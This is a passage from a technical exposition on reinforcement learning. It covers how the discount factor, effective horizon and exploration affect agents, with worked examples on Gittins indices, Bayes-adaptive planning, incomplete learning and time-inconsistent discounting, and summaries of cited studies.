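The other test is to keep the agent's data fixed and re-plan with a larger γ. If the new plan heads for a payoff already in the data, the original γ discounted that payoff too heavily. If the plan stays the same, the data may lack the payoff, which points to an exploration failure, or γ may still be too low. For a Bayesian agent, the test also requires checking where the new plan leads, because a larger γ can make the agent search for something it has never observed. The larger γ would then be correcting an exploration failure, and the change of plan would not show that the payoff was already in the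 data.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends similar checks before changing the algorithm: whether a scripted expert solves the task, whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward, and whether the reward is delayed beyond 1/(1−γ). The last is only a rough check. At γ = 0.985, the far site is 100 steps away and the effective horizon is 67, yet an informed agent still goes there because the payoff is ten times as large.

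Both kinds of failure also appear in agents built on language models. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents that choose one step at a time fail mostly because they make early moves that look attractive but ruin their later prospects. When the agents plan ahead explicitly, their remaining failures come mainly from inefficient exploration and stopping at the wrong time.

### A genetic algorithm stuck on one setting

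Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it solves OneMax, a puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden string of n bits and learns only how many positions each guess gets right. The algorithm makes new guesses by altering and recombining earlier ones. At each step the agent picks a number λ, which controls how many guesses the algorithm makes. A larger λ means more guesses per step but can reduce the number of steps, and in theory λ should rise as the guesses get closer to the hidden string. The designer wants to minimise the total number of guesses.

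Nguyen and colleagues tested PPO and DDQN, a variant of DQN, on strings of 50 to 300 bits, with ten training runs of 500,000 steps for each size. The reward at each step was the improvement in the string minus the number of guesses. With the usual γ of 0.99, the agents consistently got stuck on policies that chose λ = 1 almost everywhere. The problem worsened as the strings got longer, and the episodes got longer too. A good policy takes about 67 steps for 50 bits, which is within the effective horizon of 100 steps, but about 150 for 100 bits, which is beyond it.

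The table gives the average number of guesses used by the best policy that training produced.

| Agent | String length | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 | Policy derived from theory | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 100 | 644 | 550 | 593 | 531 |
| DDQN | 300 | 2,585 | 1,809 | 1,889 | 1,725 |
| PPO | 100 | 667 | 664 | 593 | 531 |
| PPO | 300 | 2,559 | 2,547 | 1,889 | 1,725 |

Nguyen and colleagues blame both under-exploration and a horizon that doesn't cover the episode. For DDQN, the problem seems to be planning. With λ = 1 the algorithm makes one guess per step, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted penalty for guesses can't exceed 100, however long the run lasts. The policy from theory uses 593 guesses over about 150 steps on a 100-bit string, for a discounted penalty of about 300 if the guesses are spread evenly. The string improves by only about 50 points in total under either policy,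 which can't make up the difference. The setting on which the agents got stuck therefore scores higher on the training objective than the better policy, and an agent that knew both would still choose λ = 1.

The training history fits this reading, since the agent found good policies and then left them. In a version with rescaled rewards on 100-bit strings, 29% of the policies DDQN produced during training performed about as well as the one from theory, but only 9% of those in the last quarter of training did. Nguyen and colleagues also raised the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50%, but DDQN still got worse as training went on.

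They also found a remedy that kept γ at 0.99 by subtracting a constant from every reward. They think this works by promoting exploration, because actions the agent has tried then look worse than actions it hasn't. With an automatically chosen constant, the best policy for 300 bits needed 1,797 guesses, slightly fewer than with γ = 1. But the subtraction also penalizes the agent for every step, which counts against the long runs that λ = 1 produces. It changes the training objective as well as the exploration, so its success can't show that exploration was the problem.

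PPO's results are harder to explain, because it hardly improved without the discount even though the objective no longer favors λ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues point to the variance of its returns, which grows rapidly without discounting. A week of automated tuning made training more stable but didn't produce better policies on the larger puzzles.

### Bearings that nobody repairs

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) studied six machine bearings that share one repair crew. Without repair, the bearings last between 515 and 2,803 steps, and an episode lasts 8,000. Each working bearing costs 1 per step to run, a repair costs 25 and makes the bearing as good as new, and a failure incurs a penalty that was varied from 100 to 10,000. DQN, trained with γ = 0.99, let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 of them at 10,000. A conventional planner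 constrained to prevent failures had none, at a total cost of 49,176.

Lee and colleagues attribute the neglect to discounting, because the failures lie far beyond a horizon of 100 steps. When they raised γ to 0.999, nothing changed at penalties up to 5,000, and at 10,000 the average number of failures fell only from 5.7 to 5.3. When the agent saw a coarse health category for each bearing instead of the bearing's exact remaining life, average failures at that penalty rose from 5.3 to 6.

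A simpler explanation at the four lowest of the five penalty levels is that neglect was cheaper even without discounting. A failed bearing adds no further running costs, so letting all six fail costs 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties. This is cheaper than the planner's schedule unless the penalty exceeds about 6,940. The fault lay in the cost function, which included no reward for a working machine.

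At a penalty of 10,000, repair is cheaper even with discounting. The agent could see how much life each bearing had left, so it could wait until the last step before a failure. A repair at that point costs 25, plus discounted running costs of at most 100 at γ = 0.99 or 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and prevents a loss of almost 10,000. The training objective clearly favours repair at either γ, so this isn't a planning failure.

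Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this conclusion. They multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training only, and DQN agents trained with a penalty of 50,000 still let every bearing fail. The researchers call the discounting explanation a plausible heuristic and list the exploration schedule and errors in the neural network among the other possible causes.

The exploration schedule is a plausible explanation. All of DQN's actions were random at the start of training, and 5% were at the end. If the random actions were spread evenly over the seven choices (six repairs and doing nothing), each bearing was by then still getting a random repair about once every 140 steps. At that rate, a bearing that lasts 1,637 steps has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching failure without a repair. The agent's random actions would have kept the longer-lived bearings running, so it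 would rarely have seen the failures it needed to learn to prevent. Starting some training episodes with badly worn bearings would test this explanation.

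## How much exploration a given horizon pays for

The agent had to walk 100 steps to reach the far site and risked finding nothing there. When exploring requires no walk, a short formula gives the horizon at which it becomes worthwhile.

### One untested option

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step. The known option always gives a reward of s, a number between 0 and 1. The agent has never tried the other option. With probability p it gives a reward of 1 every time, and otherwise it always gives 0, so a single try shows which is true.

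Take an agent with H steps left and no discounting. If it keeps to the known option, it earns sH. If it tries the other one, then with probability p it earns 1 on each of the H steps. With probability 1−p it earns nothing on the first step and goes back to the known option for the remaining H−1. Trying is better if

pH + (1−p)s(H−1) > sH,

which rearranges to

H > (1−p)s / (p(1−s)).

Discounting leads to the same formula, with the effective horizon N = 1/(1−γ) in place of H. The known option is worth sN, and going back to it after one step is worth γsN, which equals s(N−1) because γN = N−1. So in this problem, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 behaves exactly like one with 100 undiscounted steps to go.

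With s = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the threshold is 891 steps, or a γ of about 0.9989, so an agent with γ = 0.99 never tries the other option. Trying it would lower the expected reward on the first step by 0.89. It would also give the agent a 1% chance of an extra 0.1 on every later step, but that adds only 0.099 to the expected discounted reward.

For a designer who plans to run the agent for a million steps, the same try has an expected value of about 999. If the untested option is good, an agent that never tries it misses out on 100,000 in reward over the run, while a failed try lowers the total by 0.9.

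The threshold is the product of two odds, (1−p)/p and s/(1−s), which are 99 and 9 in this example. The table lists the threshold, in steps, for other values of p and s.

| Known option pays | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 891 | 8,991 |
| 0.99 | 891 | 9,801 | 98,901 |

An agent that already does well needs a much longer horizon to keep exploring. If the known option gives a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold is 11 times as high, mostly because a success would add only 0.01 per step instead of 0.1.

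Having more untested options doesn't make exploration more worthwhile. Suppose there are 1,000, each with an independent 1% chance of being good, so that at least one is almost certainly good. Under geometric discounting, an agent can assess each option separately using a number called the Gittins index (recounted in Yu, 2011, *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*). The agent with γ = 0.99 therefore rejects all 1,000. It would need about 100 tries on average to find a good option, and finding one would be worth at most 10 to it.

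### Why the agent never changes its mind

An agent that chooses the known option learns nothing from it, so it makes the same choice at every step, like the far-site agent that stays at home.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an even smaller example, in which an agent tries to minimise its penalties by choosing between two options. Each option has a fixed penalty that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries one and gets a penalty of 2. The other has an expected penalty of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only its next penalty repeats its first choice for ever. A horizon of four steps would be enough to make it try the other option, which adds 0.5 on average to the penalty on that step but has a one-in-four chance of reducing the penalty by 1 on every later step.

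The same argument applies to other ways of weighting future rewards. Let w be the weight on the next reward, and W the total weight on that reward and all later ones. Testing now is better than never testing if W/w exceeds the threshold. W/w is 1/(1−γ) under geometric discounting and the number of steps left under a deadline.

If W/w never rises over time, then once the known option is the best choice, it stays best at every later step. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) restates this result, which goes back to Berry and Fristedt (1979). The result also covers untested options with noisy payoffs, which take many tries to assess.

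### Planning over beliefs

The calculation for the untested option is a small case of Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the state includes both the agent's physical situation and the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments. An action can change both. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) sets out this approach for a finite number of possible environments.

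In the example the physical situation never changes, and the agent can have three beliefs about the untested option: good, bad or unsure. Their values are

V(good) = 1/(1−γ)

V(bad) = s/(1−γ)

V(unsure) = the larger of s + γV(unsure) and p + γ[pV(good) + (1−p)V(bad)].

In the last line, the known option leads from "unsure" back to "unsure", which is why the agent gets stuck.

These equations have no separate term that rewards learning, because ordinary value already includes the value of information. A Bayes-optimal agent considers the effects of "its own future changes in belief" when it plans (*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2012).

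The value of information can still be calculated separately. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines it as the increase in an optimal agent's expected return from its current physical state due to what it has learned since the start. With γ = 0.99, the unsure agent in the example has a value of 90. A successful test, which has probability 0.01, would raise this to 100, and a failed one would leave it at 90. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average. Discounting this by one step gives the 0.099 calculated above.

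By this definition, information that can't improve the agent's choices has no value. Lidayan and colleagues mention watching television, which may teach an agent a lot that it can't use. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate Bayes-adaptive planning with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a guaranteed reward of 21. In 10% of cases a nearby bush is a better source of food, but going there incurs a penalty of 5 and delays the next meal. The optimal caterpillar stays and eats if the discount factor γ is small enough. With a large enough γ, it goes to look, and returns to the weed for good if the bush is empty. They point out that Bayes-optimal agents explore only when they expect to gain by it, so they may never find the best policy.

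The agent avoids the untested option because its expected payoff is lower, not because its payoff is uncertain. Yu proves for a broad family of bandits that knowing less about an option never lowers the value of the whole problem, provided the option's expected immediate payoff stays the same. In the formula above, when the known option pays exactly p, both options have the same expected payoff, so the threshold is a single step and any longer horizon favours the untested option. At s = 0.9, the untested option has to make up for an expected payoff that is 0.89 lower.

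Exact planning over beliefs is rarely possible, because the number of possible beliefs is usually enormous or infinite. Arumugam and Singh show that planning is easier when the agent can learn everything quickly. They define the information horizon as the largest number of steps the agent might need to remove all its uncertainty, after which it can plan as it would in a known environment. The effective horizon, by contrast, measures how long the agent can benefit from what it has learned.

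### Information that takes several observations

Suppose the untested option gives no reward on its first nine tries, whether it is good or bad, and the agent learns which it is on the tenth. The agent now has to give up the known reward ten times for the same chance of improvement, so the threshold rises from 891 steps to about 9,000.

An agent that considers only what it would learn from the next try never starts exploring, whatever its horizon, because the first try can't change any decision. Simple estimates of the value of information have this weakness. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a method by Dearden and colleagues (1999) that adds to each action's expected reward the value of learning exactly how good that action is. This value is an upper bound on what one try can be worth. The survey's main criticism is that a one-step view can miss much of what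 an agent may learn from an action. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which uses the method, describes the full calculation as a planning problem over beliefs that is too large to solve quickly without approximation.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran planners on Tiger, a classic problem of this kind. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can first listen any number of times. Each listen gives a reward of −1 and points to the correct door with probability 0.85.

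After one listen, opening the door that seems safe gives an average reward of −6.5. A second listen can help only if the agent is able to listen again before choosing. Otherwise, if the two listens agree, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway, and if they disagree, the two doors are again equally likely to be safe.

The results match this reasoning. A planner that looked one observation ahead listened once, chose correctly in 84.6% of episodes and earned an average reward of −7.98. A planner that looked six steps ahead listened 4.3 times on average, chose correctly in 99.5% of episodes and earned an average reward of 5.15.

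### A sweep of the discount factor

The comparison mentioned earlier between a reward-only planner and an information-seeking one comes from Cooper and Velasquez's July 2026 study. The two search equally far ahead, but the information-seeking planner adds the expected reduction in its uncertainty to the reward. Both are given the rules and update their beliefs exactly, but they are uncertain about the hidden state, such as which door is safe. Each episode ends when the planner commits to an answer, so nothing it learns is useful in later episodes.

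In the Diagnosis task, a patient has one of four conditions. The planner can run two kinds of test before it names a condition. Each test is 80% accurate and has a reward of -1. A correct answer has a reward of 10 and a wrong one has a reward of -50. In the Bandit task, one of four slot machines gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1. The planner can inspect any machine before it picks one. Each inspection is 80% accurate and has a reward of -0.5.

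An appendix reports a sweep over four discount factors, with 500 episodes per setting. The table gives the share of episodes in which each planner chose correctly.

| γ | Effective horizon | Diagnosis, information-seeking | Diagnosis, reward only | Bandit, information-seeking | Bandit, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
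| 0.99 | 100 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1 | No limit | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the differences between the planners are small enough to be due to chance. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner does clearly better in both tasks. It also gathers much more information than at 0.95, with its average number of inspections in Bandit rising from 2.1 to 5.0 and its average number of tests in Diagnosis from 6.1 to 9.9.

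Cooper and Velasquez conclude in their discussion that, when there are several kinds of observation, the advantage of information-seeking requires a γ of at least 0.99. The success rates support this, although elsewhere they call performance robust across the four discount factors. The advantage in reward is smaller because the extra observations lower the reward. At γ = 0.99, the average reward in Diagnosis is −1.56 with information-seeking and −1.65 without it.

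Their explanation is that a low γ shortens the effective horizon to fewer steps than the planner needs for its observations. This doesn't fit Bandit, where about five inspections are enough and the effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps.

A better explanation is that each inspection delays the prize, and discounting lowers the value of a delayed prize. Suppose the information-seeking planner, which looks two inspections ahead, has inspected one machine and the result was favourable. That machine is now the best one with probability 0.57, and picking it is worth 6.14. If inspections are equally accurate for good and bad machines, the planner values another inspection at 6.29 with no discounting, 6.20 at γ = 0.99 and 5.86 at γ = 0.95. It therefore keeps inspecting at γ = 0.99 and stops at γ = 0.95, as in the experiment. At γ = 0.95, a one-step delay reduces a prize of 6 by about 0.3, while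 the planner's bonus for the information from one inspection is at most 0.19.

A low γ can discourage exploration even when the benefits of exploring arrive well within the effective horizon. In the problem with the untested option, it mainly reduces the benefit of a test, while in Bandit it mainly increases the loss from exploring, because the agent earns nothing until it stops looking.

### Deadlines and growing horizons

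An agent with a deadline should test an unknown option early or not at all. In a run of 1,000 steps with s = 0.9 and p = 0.01, testing is worthwhile only in the first 109 steps, and is most valuable on the first. If the option appears halfway through, the agent should ignore it, because the remaining steps, about 500, are too few to justify a test.

The designer would agree if the deadline is real. If the deadline only marks a reset between attempts at the same task, the knowledge could still be useful in later attempts, but the agent will test only if training gives those attempts some weight.

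Under power discounting, with weights of 1/(k(k+1)), W/w is k+1 at step k, so an agent that is too short-sighted to test at first will eventually test. With s = 0.9 and p = 0.01, it tests at about step 1,780. From about step 891 it prefers testing to never testing, but it still prefers to wait, because the weight on the reward lost during the test falls faster than the weight on the benefits. In a run of a million steps, this delay would reduce the designer's expected reward by less than 2.

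*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar change in a simulation. At each step the agent could either take an immediate reward of 4 or move one step closer to a reward of 1,000, which took six steps to reach. Over 200 steps, an agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000, and one that always took the small reward earned 792. The agent with power discounting took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then alternated, and finally went only for the large one, earning 15,412. These agents knew the environment, so the simulation concerns delayed payoffs rather than exploration, but it shows a growing horizon changing an agent's behaviour partway through its life.

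### Plans that the agent never carries out

In the problem with the untested option, a window that slides forward doesn't lead the agent to put off testing. With a window of 1,000 steps, testing now is worth 0.109 and testing at the next step is worth 0.108, so the agent tests at once.

The trouble comes when waiting improves the payoff. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step window plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. When that step arrives, the window includes the 3/4, so the agent waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects the reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits until the third step and collects 3/4.

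Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth use this kind of window. Lattimore and Hutter write that this rarely seems to cause serious problems in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward endless waiting.

An unlimited horizon can have the same effect. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for n days in a row can then take n² days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000. The best plan for a longer lifetime starts with a longer period of work, so an agent that maximises reward over an unlimited lifetime works for ever and earns nothing.

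Present bias can make an agent postpone exploration indefinitely. Suppose a test gives a reward of −1 on the day the agent runs it and a reward of 1.5 later, and the agent values every future reward at half its size. Testing today is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Testing tomorrow is worth half of −1 + 1.5, or 0.25, so the agent plans to test tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and postpones the test again, so it never runs the test.

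The same bias prevents exploration in the 891-step example, even in a run of a million steps. An agent that halves every reward after the current one values testing now at about 499.1 and testing at the next step at about 499.6. It therefore keeps postponing the test until fewer than about 900 steps remain, when the test is no longer worth making. The cause is this halving, not a short horizon or a low estimate of the untested option's value.

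Lamont and colleagues produced the same pattern with hyperbolic discounting. They describe the agent at one setting as "eternally procrastinating". At every step, it planned to take the small reward now and start towards the large one at the next step. It did this 200 times and earned a reward of 792.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent, meaning that it never changes its plans merely because time has passed, if and only if the weights it uses at each step are proportional to the weights it gave those same dates at the start. The agent with present bias fails this condition because today it gives equal weight to tomorrow and the day after, but tomorrow it will give the first of those days twice the weight of the second. Small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, do little harm because the loss is at most about the sum of the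 changes in the weights from one step to the next.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows it is inconsistent. It can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. Such an agent may still never test. If a test gives up 1 unit of reward and gains 1.5, testing today is worse than never testing, so no self tests. Today's self would still give up as much as 0.25 in reward to force tomorrow's self to test. In the million-step example, an agent that foresaw its delays would test within about the first 900 steps, because testing now is much better than never testing.

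## Optimal agents that settle on the worse option for good

When a single try reveals exactly how good an option is, an agent can miss a better option only by never trying it. But most rewards are noisy, so an agent can also try the best option, have bad luck, and stop before learning how good it is. The agent then gathers no more evidence about that option, so it never corrects the mistake.

This happens even to agents that plan perfectly. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, call the result the Incomplete Learning Theorem and credit it to papers from 1974, 1992 and 2000. It applies to bandits under four premises:

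- Rewards are noisy, so no finite number of tries reveals an option's average reward for certain.
- The discount factor γ is fixed below 1.
- The options are independent, so trying one teaches the agent nothing about the others.
- The agent maximises expected discounted reward, given its prior.

Under these premises and mild conditions on the prior, the agent has a positive probability of permanently abandoning the best option. Learning is complete if the agent's beliefs converge to the truth, and incomplete if they may converge to something else.

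### The Gittins index

Suppose an agent chooses at every step between two options that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. The known option gives 1 with probability 0.6. The unknown option also gives 1 with a fixed probability, but the agent initially treats every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The Gittins index of the unknown option is the success rate that a known option would need for the agent to be indifferent between them. Brânzei and Peres (2019) use this definition in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* and note that the index is always higher than the unknown option's expected success rate. The difference reflects the value of what the agent may learn.

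Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give an equivalent definition of the index as a ratio. For any rule for when to stop trying the option, the ratio is the expected discounted reward up to that point divided by the expected discounted number of tries. The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule achieves.

For example, the agent could stop at the first failure. Under the uniform prior, the first i tries all succeed with probability 1/(i+1), so the ratio is

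(1/2 + γ/3 + γ²/4 + …) / (1 + γ/2 + γ²/3 + …).

At γ = 0.9 this is 1.73/2.56, or about 0.68. The best stopping rule, which allows some failures after enough successes, raises it to 0.70.

To compute the index, a program guesses a value for the known option and works backwards from a step so distant that later rewards hardly count (Villar and colleagues use 750 tries for γ = 0.99). It raises the guess if trying the unknown option is worth more than switching to the known one, lowers it if not, and repeats this until the two are equal.

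Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that an agent with any number of independent options maximises its expected discounted reward by always choosing the one with the highest index, so it can assess each option separately.

### One failure can be enough

The table gives the index of the unknown option after different results. The values for γ = 0.99 come from a table published by Villar and colleagues, and the values for γ = 0.9 come from the same calculation.

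| Results so far | Expected reward of the next try | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 failures | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 1 success, 3 failures | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Suppose the unknown option's true success rate is 0.7, so it is the better one. Both agents start by trying it, because its index is above 0.6. The first try fails with probability 0.3. If it does, the index falls to 0.50 for the agent with γ = 0.9, which takes the known option from then on. The index is still 0.70 for the agent with γ = 0.99, so that agent tries the unknown option again.

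A short calculation confirms that the agent with γ = 0.9 is right to quit by its own objective. After k failures and no successes, another try has an expected reward of 1/(k+2), compared with 0.6 from the known option. If that try revealed the true success rate exactly, the agent could gain an average of 0.4ᵏ⁺²/(k+2) on every later step by choosing the better option. No real try can teach it more than that, so the agent quits if

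0.6 − 1/(k+2) > γ/(1−γ) × 0.4ᵏ⁺²/(k+2).

With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.267 and the right side is 0.192. When the agent quits, it still assigns a 16% probability to the unknown option being better.

It also quits if one success is followed by two failures, so it has about a 36% chance of abandoning the better option within three tries. The agent with γ = 0.99 is less likely to make this mistake. During its first eight tries, it quits if failures outnumber successes by two, which happens about 16% of the time when the true success rate is 0.7.

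A longer horizon makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. By the inequality above, an agent with γ = 0.999 quits after at most five failures in a row at the start, and an agent with γ = 0.9999 quits after at most seven. If the true success rate is 0.7, those runs have probabilities of 0.24% and 0.02%. As k grows, the left side approaches 0.6 and the right side approaches 0, so for every γ below 1, some finite run of failures is enough to make the agent quit.

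An agent can't make the opposite mistake forever, because if it keeps trying an option that is worse than the known one, it eventually sees enough evidence to quit. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, describe the same asymmetry in a model of people deciding whether to invest effort, for example in schoolwork. People with low ability eventually stop, which is best for them, but some people with high ability have bad luck and stop too. In this model, the neglected option also gets worse with time, because a student who stops working falls behind. Fryer and Harms conclude that programs to raise achievement should reach students when they are close to giving up, or require them to make the effort.

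### A seller who doesn't know the demand

Economists first studied incomplete learning as a pricing problem. Rothschild (1974) considered a monopolist who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts his finding that a seller who maximises discounted profit over an unlimited future may never learn the true demand. Each price works like a slot machine with unknown odds, and a few customers who happen not to buy can lead the seller to abandon the best price.

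Later papers showed that this result does not depend on Rothschild's setting. Banks and Sundaram (1992) allowed a countably infinite number of independent options, each with a finite number of possible reward distributions. They proved that whenever an optimal agent picks an option, there is a positive probability that it will keep picking that option for ever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, used the Gittins index to prove incomplete learning for a general class of reward distributions, and attributed it to discounting.

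McLennan (1984) shows that a seller can settle on a worse price for good even when free to experiment with slightly different prices. The seller can choose any price in a range and knows that demand follows one of two straight lines, but doesn't know which. At the price where the lines cross, customers are equally likely to buy under both, so their decisions reveal nothing about which line is correct.

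An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how a seller can get stuck at an uninformative price. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. The best prices are 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second, but at a price of 1 both models give the same probability of a sale, 0.5. If the seller assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second model, the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. A seller who considers only that customer charges 1, learns nothing about which model is correct, and so charges every later customer 1 as well. The seller earns an average of 0.50 per customer for ever, whereas the best price would earn 0.54 under the first model or 0.53 under the second.

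A seller who starts with a different belief can still converge to 2/3. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each sale reveals less, so the belief changes more slowly. McLennan proved that this convergence can happen with positive probability even to a seller who takes the future into account, and Harrison and colleagues call the discounting "crucial" to this result.

But in this problem a high enough γ can prevent the trap. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to more possible models and more dimensions of choice, and shows that such traps exist when γ is small but positive. It also notes that when γ is close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake. In McLennan's example, the optimal price then jumps from one side of the crossing point to the other. This differs from the bandit because the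 seller gets stuck while still very uncertain, and so has much to gain from learning. In the bandit, a run of failures can make the agent as pessimistic as it takes to stop it from testing.

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, by Easley and Kiefer (1988), covers a much wider class of problems. Under general conditions an agent's beliefs converge, but whether they converge to the truth depends on the problem, and the paper gives examples of both outcomes. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) analysed deterministic payoffs before adding noise. They found that even without noise the agent may never obtain the highest possible payoff, and that whether it does depends on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness.

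### When options inform about one another

Learning can be complete at any γ if every option reveals something about the others. Mersereau and colleagues study a model in which each option's average reward is a + bZ, where a and b are known numbers that differ between options and Z is an unknown number shared by all of them. If b is never zero, every try gives some information about Z. They prove that the agent then learns Z in the limit under any policy, even the greedy one, which always takes the option with the highest expected immediate reward. Once the agent's uncertainty is small enough compared with the gap between the two best options, the greedy choice is also optimal, so the agent settles on the best option.

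Incomplete learning returns if even one option has b = 0. The reward from that option gives no information about Z, so an agent that chooses it has no reason to switch. The known option that pays 0.6 has the same effect. Mersereau and colleagues prove that, when rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, an optimal agent may then settle on the uninformative option even though another is better.

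*Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits* by Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studies how much information options must share for an agent to succeed without deliberate exploration. The agent knows that the true rewards belong to a finite set of possibilities. Its regret grows more slowly than time if and only if the problem meets a condition called partial identifiability, and grows in proportion to time otherwise. When the condition holds, the agent doesn't need a long horizon, because it learns what it needs from exploiting.

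Information can also come from another agent. Brânzei and Peres study two agents that see each other's choices but not rewards. If both maximise their joint reward, they explore in some cases where a single agent would not, because what one learns can benefit both. If each gains only at the other's expense, they explore less than a single agent would, because a competitor can copy a discovery. Their bound implies that with a uniform prior and γ = 0.99, neither competitor tries the unknown option if the known one yields a reward above about 0.69, whereas a single agent would try it if the known reward were as high as 0.87.

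### What happens as the horizon grows

Kelly (1981) studied the limit as γ approaches 1, for independent success-or-failure options with the same prior. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) cites this work for the only case where the optimal solution is known analytically. In the limit, the optimal agent always chooses the option with the fewest failures so far. If every option sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the agent keeps trying all of them and eventually learns their success rates.

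Complete learning in this sense doesn't guarantee high reward. If two options succeed 70% and 60% of the time, the rule keeps their numbers of failures about equal, so the agent uses the better option only 4/7 of the time (57%). It keeps gathering information but never uses it. An agent with γ slightly below 1 follows the rule for a long time and then settles on one option, which has a small chance of being the worse one.

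A deadline gives a more useful result. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaces γ with a known number of steps and recomputes each option's index from the number of steps left. The rewards have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If m steps remain, an option's index is its estimated reward plus a bonus of at most

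σ√(2 log(m / log^1.5 m)),

where σ is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the option's average reward. This is about 2.8σ with 1,000 steps left and 4.4σ with a million, so an agent with more time gives an unlucky option more chances.

The strategy tries each option once and then has regret over n steps of at most a constant times the sum of log(n)/Δ + Δ over the worse options, where Δ is the gap between an option's average reward and the best option's. If the agent settles on a worse option for good in the first half of the run with probability q, its regret is at least qΔn/2, so the bound requires q to shrink roughly in proportion to log(n)/n as n grows. With a fixed γ, the probability of settling early on a worse option is the same however long the deployment is, so regret grows in proportion to n.

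Lattimore's strategy isn't always optimal for a fixed deadline, because choosing the highest index is optimal in general only under geometric discounting. But Lattimore proves that with two options, the optimal Bayesian plan has the same kind of regret guarantees. Incomplete learning therefore results from a planning horizon that stays short while the deployment gets longer, not from Bayesian planning as such.

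The strategy also requires the designer to know the deadline. In *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, Farias and Gutin (2022) remove this requirement by raising γ as the agent gets older. For example, if γ is 1 − 1/t at step t, the effective horizon always equals the agent's age. They use an approximation that slightly overestimates the index but is much quicker to compute. For success-or-failure options, they prove that regret grows as slowly as any consistently good algorithm can achieve, including the constant factor. Another way to handle an unknown deadline is to restart a fixed-deadline strategy with longer and longer deadlines, but Farias and Gutin report that one version did almost ten times worse than a standard method based on upper confidence bounds.

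### Has anything failed?

An agent that abandons the better option after one failure has maximised its own objective, as has the far-site agent that stays at home. Much of the economics literature treats incomplete learning as a possible outcome of rational behaviour.

Settling on the worse option is a failure relative to the designer's objective. Suppose a designer plans to run the agent for a million steps and has the same beliefs as the agent after its first failure. For this designer, knowing the unknown option's true success rate would add an average of 0.0213 to the reward per step, or about 21,000 over the run. Another try lowers the expected reward on that step by only 0.27. The designer would therefore keep testing the option, although neither the designer nor the agent knows that its true success rate is 0.7.

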